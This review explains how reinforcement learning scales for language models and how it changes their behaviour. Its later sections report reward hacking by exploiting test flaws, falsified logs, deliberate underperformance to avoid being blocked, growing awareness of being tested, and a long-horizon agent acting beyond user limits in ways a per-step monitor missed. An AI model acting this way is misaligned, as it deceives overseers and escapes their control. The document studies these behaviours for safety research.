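Khatri and colleagues, at Meta and several universities, tested how predictable RL is by training language models on mathematics problems. They fitted each run to an S-shaped curve:

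R − R₀ = (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid / C)^B)

R is the share of attempts that succeed after compute C, and R₀ is the share before RL. A is the ceiling that R would approach with unlimited compute. C_mid is the compute at which the run reaches half of the possible gain, and B is the steepness of the curve. The team fitted the curve to the first 50,000 GPU-hours of a run with an 8-billion-parameter model, and the curve closely predicted the results of the next 50,000.

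Computing the model's last layer at higher numerical precision raised the ceiling from 52% to 61%. Larger batches, longer answers and a different training objective also raised it. Most other choices mainly affected how quickly a run approached its ceiling. Once the team had combined the best choices, undoing any one of them made little difference to the ceiling, so their effects do not simply add up.

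Longer answers and larger batches slowed progress at first but improved performance later. A developer who compared methods using short runs could therefore choose one that levels off at lower performance. A larger model surpassed the 8-billion-parameter model's final performance with a sixth of the RL compute.

Returns diminished quickly in this study. Khatri and colleagues measured a steepness, B, of about 2 for their best method. At that value, a run achieves half of its possible gain at C_mid, 90% at three times that compute, and 99% at ten times. Going from 20% to 80% of the possible gain takes only four times as much compute. B would have to be about 0.3 for the same increase to take 10,000 times as much compute, as in Ord's estimate.

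The tests and models differ, so the numbers are not directly comparable. The gap may exist because Khatri and colleagues used a fixed set of about 53,000 problems, so more compute meant more passes over them. If OpenAI kept adding harder problems and longer answers, it would have repeatedly raised the performance ceiling, and several short, steep improvements could look like one long, gradual one. If this explanation is right, a developer who keeps training on the same tasks soon gains almost nothing from more compute.

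Khatri and colleagues study mathematics and some programming, with one reply per problem. They leave RL over many turns to future work, so nobody can yet use their curve to predict the performance ceiling of a 300-turn agent.

### How the best share changes with the budget

No large developer has published a comparison of training runs that spend different shares of the same total compute on RL. Shen, Li and colleagues (2026) made this comparison for chess, where training takes little enough compute to repeat, in *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training*. They pretrained small models on human games, then taught them by imitation to write out possible continuations before moving. Finally, they applied RL on puzzles, giving a reward of 1 only if every move in the solution was right.

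The best share of compute to spend on RL grew with the total compute budget, from 5% to 32% for a model with 20 million parameters. When the budget was small, a weak starting model limited what RL could do, so extra compute was better spent on pretraining. As the budget grew, further pretraining helped less and RL became the better use of additional compute.

Each tenfold increase in RL compute also added more points when the model had been pretrained on more games. The same pattern appeared when the team trained a 1-billion-parameter language model on mathematical text. Cursor found something similar on a smaller scale when it gave three copies of a Qwen model different amounts of further pretraining on code, then identical RL. The copies that predicted code better earned higher rewards.

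These results give developers a reason to increase the RL share as they grow, but the percentages should not be applied to large language models, because the chess models were tiny and all their pretraining was on the game they were later tested on. The conclusion also depends on measuring success with one attempt per puzzle. With 16 attempts, RL added little for the larger models, and more pretraining was often the better choice.

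### Whether good tasks are scarcer than compute

If a model soon stops learning from a fixed set of tasks, a developer with a large RL budget needs a steady supply of new ones. Each agent task needs an environment, which consists of the software the agent works in and a check that scores the result. Some researchers argue that environments are now scarcer than compute.

Cursor never trains on the same prompt twice, so the number of tasks limits the length of a run. As Composer 2.5 trained, it began to solve most of its tasks, and Cursor had to select and create harder ones during the run. Cursor used 25 times as many synthetic tasks for Composer 2.5 as for Composer 2. In one type of task, an agent deletes a feature from a working program, and the model being trained has to rebuild it so that the program's original tests pass.

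More attempts per task can only partly replace new tasks. *IsoCompute Playbook* (2026) found that the best number of attempts per problem rises with available compute and then levels off. Khatri and colleagues reached a higher performance ceiling by dropping problems once the model solved them in at least 90% of its attempts.

In Redwood Research's *Trust me bro, just one more RL scale up* (2025), Ryan Greenblatt disputes a stronger version of the argument, that developers have so far scaled RL with poor environments and progress will jump once they get good ones. He expects better environments to drive a substantial part of future progress, but thinks they also drove much of the progress in late 2024 and 2025. The existing trend would then already include their effect, and environments would have to keep improving just to sustain it. Progress would jump only if environments had been much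 more neglected than other ways of improving models, and he sees little public evidence of that.

Greenblatt also doubts that money is the obstacle. An AI company that spends tens of billions of dollars a year could spend one billion on a million environments at $1,000 each. He estimates that training on one hard programming task takes 100 to 1,000 attempts at $0.10 to $1 each, for a total of $10 to $1,000 in compute, so a developer could reasonably spend a similar amount on creating the task.

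A commenter, jsd, compared this with another estimate, which assumes that each attempt uses 500,000 tokens at $15 per million, and so costs $7.50. If each task is used five times, with 64 attempts each time, the compute costs $2,400 per task. So even a task that took a skilled person about a day to write could cost less than the compute used to train on it.

The supply of good tasks therefore matters more than their cost. T1's developers had access to tasks that cost about five cents each, but many failed a quality check. If models learn as much from generated tasks as from handmade ones, compute is a tighter limit than the supply of tasks, because training on a task costs thousands of times more than generating it. If they don't, developers need many skilled people to write and check tasks, and hiring and organising them takes time.

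Greenblatt guessed in 2025 that AI would need an 80% time horizon of at least 24 hours to make good RL environments mostly unaided, and that this was perhaps three years away. He expected AI to help make environments well before then, and it already does. Cursor uses earlier versions of Composer to set up and verify environments for training later versions.

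## How behaviour changes with more reinforcement learning

More RL can change how an agent works as well as how often it succeeds. During training, an agent may start making more unnecessary tool calls, learn to exploit flaws in the scoring, or reason more about whether someone is testing it. Comparing checkpoints from a single run gives the clearest evidence of these changes, because the checkpoints share the same pretraining and tasks. Comparing released models is less informative, because developers usually change several things between models.

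### Unnecessary tool calls

An agent rewarded only for its final answer is not penalised for unnecessary searches. *Efficient Agentic Reinforcement Learning with On-Policy Intrinsic Knowledge Boundary Enhancement* (Chen, Zong et al., 2026) trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model with GRPO to answer factual questions using a Wikipedia search tool. Over 300 updates, searches per training batch rose from about 320 to more than 370, and the average response grew from about 2,300 tokens to more than 2,500.

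The team also tracked questions that the model had answered correctly at update 20 with two searches or fewer. By update 240, it used more searches on these questions and got some of them wrong because the results misled it. In one training example, a search for one woman returned pages about another with a similar name, and the model treated the two women as the same person, though it answered correctly when it had to rely on memory. This comparison probably exaggerates the growth in searches, because the team selected questions on which the model had happened to search very little. The batch totals, which avoid that problem, grew by about 16%.

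On questions that need several facts, the model averaged 3.16 searches after RL, compared with 3.43 for the original model with a prompt alone. The two set-ups may differ in other ways, but the number of searches can grow during an RL run without ending up higher than it was before RL.

Chen and colleagues also prevented the growth without shortening the run, using a method called AKBE. The model attempts each question with and without the search tool. It then learns to imitate the attempt from memory if that was correct, and otherwise the correct attempt with the fewest searches. With AKBE, searches per batch stayed at about 290 to 300. At test time, the agent made 18% fewer searches than with ordinary RL and was 1.85 points more accurate on average across seven tests. Another method, which rewarded the agent for using fewer searches, cut them further, to 2.06 per question, but accuracy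 on the multi-fact questions fell from 45.4% to 41.3%. The number of redundant calls depends heavily on what the training rewards, as well as on how long it lasts.

### When reward hacking begins

Reward hacking means earning a reward by exploiting a flaw in the scoring instead of doing the task. For example, an agent that has to write a sorting program might find the test's expected output and print it. T1's developers made this possible by running their checks in a sandbox the agent controlled.

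Training graphs are noisy, so researchers need a rule for deciding when reward hacking begins. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) compares the reward used in training with a "clean" reward meant to be free of the flaw being exploited. It defines the start of hacking as the first update where both the gap between the two rewards and the share of high-scoring answers that use the shortcut have passed their thresholds. The paper tries 12 pairs of thresholds and uses the most common starting point. That point varied substantially across the six kinds of hacking it reproduced.

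*SimHack* (2026) recorded 325 RL runs on programming problems, update by update. How often a model hacked before RL was not enough to predict when hacking would increase sharply, because training settings and chance also mattered. More attempts per problem made the increase start earlier. Hacking was also worse when problems were ordered from easy to hard, which is a drawback for developers who start with short tasks to make success more common.

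The paper's method predicts when hacking will begin without running the training, with a median error of 11.3%. Using its predictions to order the problems and identify risky ones delayed hacking by 96.6% and improved task performance. If hacking would otherwise have begun at update 100, it would instead begin at about update 197. A developer who stopped both runs at update 150 would find hacking only in the run that didn't use the predictions, even though both had the same amount of RL.

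Reward hacking learned in one environment can appear in another. *Countdown-Code* (2026) trained models in an environment built for studying reward hacking, first by imitation and then by RL, and tested them on HumanEval, a separate set of programming problems. An 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model's hacking rate on HumanEval was 3% after imitation and 17% after RL. A Qwen2.5 coding model's rate rose from 4% before either stage to 41% after both. The Qwen3 result is better evidence about RL because it measures hacking between the two stages.

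These experiments used environments that could be hacked, so they show what RL can teach when the scoring is flawed, but not how often reward hacking happens in a large developer's training. In the part of o3's training that OpenAI later examined, successful reward hacking remained very rare across all the training environments.

### Reasoning about being tested

Evaluation awareness means that a model recognises or suspects that it is being tested. If a model behaves well only when it suspects a test, safety tests will make it look safer than it is.

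OpenAI's *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (2026) examined a stretch of o3's RL before any safety training. Copies of the model took alignment tests, which check for behaviour such as lying about finished work. The share of attempts in which the model's written reasoning mentioned an alignment test rose from 2% to 20.6%, although the RL had not included such tests. On tests of ability, the share stayed at zero.

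OpenAI also tracked metagaming, its term for a broader category of reasoning about scoring or oversight that isn't part of the scenario. Metagaming increased on both kinds of test. Longer reasoning can't fully explain the increase, because metagaming also rose in a test where reasoning length barely changed. Incentives seem to matter more. In one test, the model learned that scoring above a threshold would block its deployment, and its reasoning about evaluation increased over training. There was no such increase when scoring below the threshold would block deployment instead.

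The model's reasoning changed more than its actions. It searched more often for a grader it assumed was present, but the rate of misaligned actions fluctuated with no significant net change. Its reasoning also became harder to follow. It increasingly used words such as "watchers" and "scoreboard" for oversight outside the scenario, and the researchers needed extensive manual review to spot this.

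Later training had very different effects on different tests:

| Test | Metagaming, end of this RL | Metagaming, released o3 | Misaligned actions, end of this RL | Misaligned actions, released o3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Falsifying a log under pressure | 54.9% | 2.7% | 95.2% | 0.7% |
| Underperforming on purpose to avoid being blocked | 23.5% | 54.5% | 1.7% | 10.8% |

OpenAI can't yet tell whether the model improved on the log test because it learned to behave well for good reasons or because it stopped writing down its reasoning about oversight.

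Evaluation awareness does not always increase during RL, as it did in o3. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau, 2026) tested the open OLMo models at each stage of training and found that evaluation awareness was already present after pretraining, increased during imitation and then remained stable. In *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, a discussion published by the research organisation FAR.AI, Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research says that the awareness in Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 seems to have come mostly from alignment training, whereas OpenAI's model seems to have acquired it from RL for capabilities.

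### Differences between released models

In June 2026, METR (2026) tried to measure the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and found that the result depended mostly on how it counted cheating. METR defines cheating as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using methods the task forbids. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer.

| Treatment of cheating attempts | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
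|---|---|---|
| Count as failures (METR's usual method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | More than 270 hours | Not given |

The highest estimate is about 24 times the lowest. Excluding attempts that involved cheating removes all the data for several of the long tasks that affect the estimate most. METR considers none of the three estimates robust. It believes, based on other benchmarks and the long-term trend, that the model's real ability was not far beyond that of its rivals.

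GPT-5.6 Sol had the highest rate of detected cheating of any public model METR had tested in the same kind of harness. We can't tell whether more RL caused this, because OpenAI has not disclosed how much RL this model or its predecessors had. METR also notes that the harness's prompts and the wording of tasks can affect cheating. Greater ability could raise the rate too, even if the model is no more inclined to cheat. For example, if two models both look for exploits on 20% of tasks, and the weaker one finds a working exploit a tenth of the time and the stronger one half of the time, they cheat successfully on 2% and 10% of tasks.

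OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes an internal model trained to work alone for very long periods. When it reached a restriction, it often kept trying, while earlier models usually stopped, and it sometimes acted outside the limits its users had set. In some of these attempts each step looked acceptable, so a monitor that checked one action at a time could miss them. OpenAI paused access, added monitoring of whole attempts, and later restored limited access.

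Here too, OpenAI does not report the amount of RL or compare versions of the model that differ only in RL. The model was more capable than its predecessors and worked for longer, and longer work alone gives an agent more chances to do something unwanted. If an agent has a 0.1% chance of an unauthorised action at each step, it will take at least one such action in about 5% of 50-step tasks and 63% of 1,000-step tasks. OpenAI also found that its models retained instructions less well during long attempts. Additional training to retain them kept the model within its instructions for longer.

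### Would less RL be safer?

RL reinforces any behaviour that earns reward, which could include deceiving people or gaining power. Leong (2024) therefore asked whether developers should use as little RL as possible to reach a given level of capability (*Does reducing the amount of RL for a given capability level make AI safer?*).

*AGI with RL is Bad News for Safety* argues for relying on imitation of human text. Training a model to predict what people write does little to push it beyond human ability or toward planning far ahead, and people can read its reasoning. The essay accepts light RL that makes a model more helpful without making it much more capable, but warns that open-ended RL rewards planning and results, so the written reasoning may stop reflecting how the model reaches its answers. OpenAI's difficulty with o3's unusual vocabulary gives this concern some support, though researchers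 could still interpret the words once they found them.

Some supporters think imitation and light RL, combined with tools and many attempts per task, could produce systems that do AI safety research about as well as people. These systems could then help developers before heavier RL was needed. Critics point to AlphaStar, which needed a vast amount of RL after imitating human StarCraft games. Supporters reply that StarCraft is a poor guide to language models because it is a narrow game with an easy reward and far less human data to imitate.

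Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, expects powerful abilities to require much more RL. His example is an AI that thinks of an original business, founds the company and grows it to a billion dollars a year in revenue without human help. Nobody can record demonstrations of an original plan before someone has thought of it, and founders can't write down their every thought. If RL is the only way to build such systems, developers who follow advice to avoid it can't build them.

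A critic of this view proposed that, instead of using RL, developers could label a large set of recorded attempts as good or bad, train a model to predict both kinds, and then have it generate only the good kind. Its behaviour should be easier to predict because it would stay close to the data. This works only if the data already contain attempts that are good enough, which Byrnes doubts.

Byrnes also set the challenge of building, without RL, a superhuman player for a chess variant in which rooks and bishops can move at most four squares. Someone pointed out that an old chess program with edited rules would probably work, because it chooses moves by searching ahead. Byrnes accepted that his example was a bad one. Businesses have no such exact rules to search through, so this solution doesn't carry over to his main case.

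A third position is that the amount of RL matters less than how freely the optimiser can depart from what the designers intended. Suppose a developer wants a simulated robot to walk. With the same number of episodes, a reward for distance alone would allow the robot to exploit an error in the physics and fly across the room, while a reward for matching recordings of human walking would allow very little except walking.

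On this view, current RL is less open-ended than it sounds, because an agent is almost never able to reach a reward at the end of a long task without guidance from pretraining, demonstrations or partial rewards. Such guidance does not make every strategy predictable. DeepMind's MuZero, which learned chess and other games by planning with a learned model, found strategies that nobody could have predicted from its design. People could still be confident that MuZero would only play the game, but there is no similar natural limit on what an agent with access to a company's computers might do.

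A model trained with less RL might also need more underlying ability to be equally useful, and that ability could itself be dangerous. It may therefore be better to avoid specific kinds of RL, such as RL that rewards results the agent can easily fake, than to minimise the total. The experiments with *SimHack* and AKBE support this approach, since changing the tasks or the training signal altered behaviour without any reduction in RL.

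Replacing RL with imitation may not help if the demonstrations come from an RL-trained model, as OpenResearcher's did, because the student model can copy the teacher's unwanted behaviours along with its skills.

### How much RL shapes a model's character

Even when a developer spends as much compute on RL as on pretraining, RL may have much less influence on the resulting model. Pretraining provides one signal per token, while RL provides one per attempt. If each attempt takes 1,000 tokens, RL would have to account for 99.9% of all training tokens to give the model as many signals as pretraining. For agents whose attempts take a million tokens, it would have to account for 99.9999%. This argument resembles Ord's, but it counts signals rather than information per token.

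Counting training signals is a crude way to measure their influence, because a single RL reward changes the probability of every token in an attempt. A reward can also directly affect whether the model cheats, whereas most pretraining signals teach it facts and phrasing. In *Countdown-Code*, the 8-billion-parameter model's hacking rate rose from 3% to 17% after an RL run that was almost certainly tiny compared with its pretraining.

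Models from different companies have noticeably different personalities, and they program better than you would expect from imitating the web. This shows that training after pretraining has a large effect, but not how much RL contributed, because this training includes imitation as well as RL.

*It's Just a Small Weapon* (2026) tested whether character training, which teaches a model chosen rules or values, can withstand later RL. The researchers gave this training to versions of OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, then trained them with RL on programming tasks that could be hacked. They measured hacking on new tasks whose tests contradicted the instructions, so an honest solution could not pass. Character training did not prevent reward hacking, so RL can evidently change a specific behaviour that earlier training was meant to protect. This doesn't mean that RL replaced the rest of the model's character.

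### What a test would need

To find out whether less RL is safer, researchers would need models of equal ability that differ only in how much RL they had. This is hard to arrange, because RL usually raises ability. A model with less RL needs something else to catch up, such as more pretraining, and that could also change its behaviour.

A developer could separate these effects by pretraining several models to different levels, giving them all the same RL training, and saving copies of each throughout. Some copies would have similar scores but different amounts of RL. Comparing many such pairs, along with copies that had the same RL but different pretraining, would show whether RL predicts bad behaviour after controlling for ability. Any demonstrations would have to come from people or from models without RL.

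The test tasks and scoring should also stay the same throughout. *Questioning Instrumental Convergence in RLVR* (2026) did this when it tested whether models seek power or resources as a means to other goals, giving the same 76 tasks to 16 saved copies of an OLMo model. Measuring rare behaviour takes many more attempts than that. Distinguishing a hacking rate of 2% from one of 4% takes about 1,100 attempts per model, and each training run would need repeating because the onset of hacking depends partly on chance.

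The closest existing comparison is between two larger OLMo models, OLMo-3-32B-Think and OLMo-3.1-32B-Think. They share pretraining, imitation data and RL data, but the later model had about three more weeks of RL. Researchers at the AI company Goodfire and the UK AI Security Institute found that the later model mentioned the possibility of a test nearly twice as often. This is hard to reconcile with Heidari and colleagues' finding that awareness was stable after imitation, although they also measured awareness in the models' internal activity. The extra RL may also have made the later model more capable, so even this comparison can't separate the effect of RL from that of ability.
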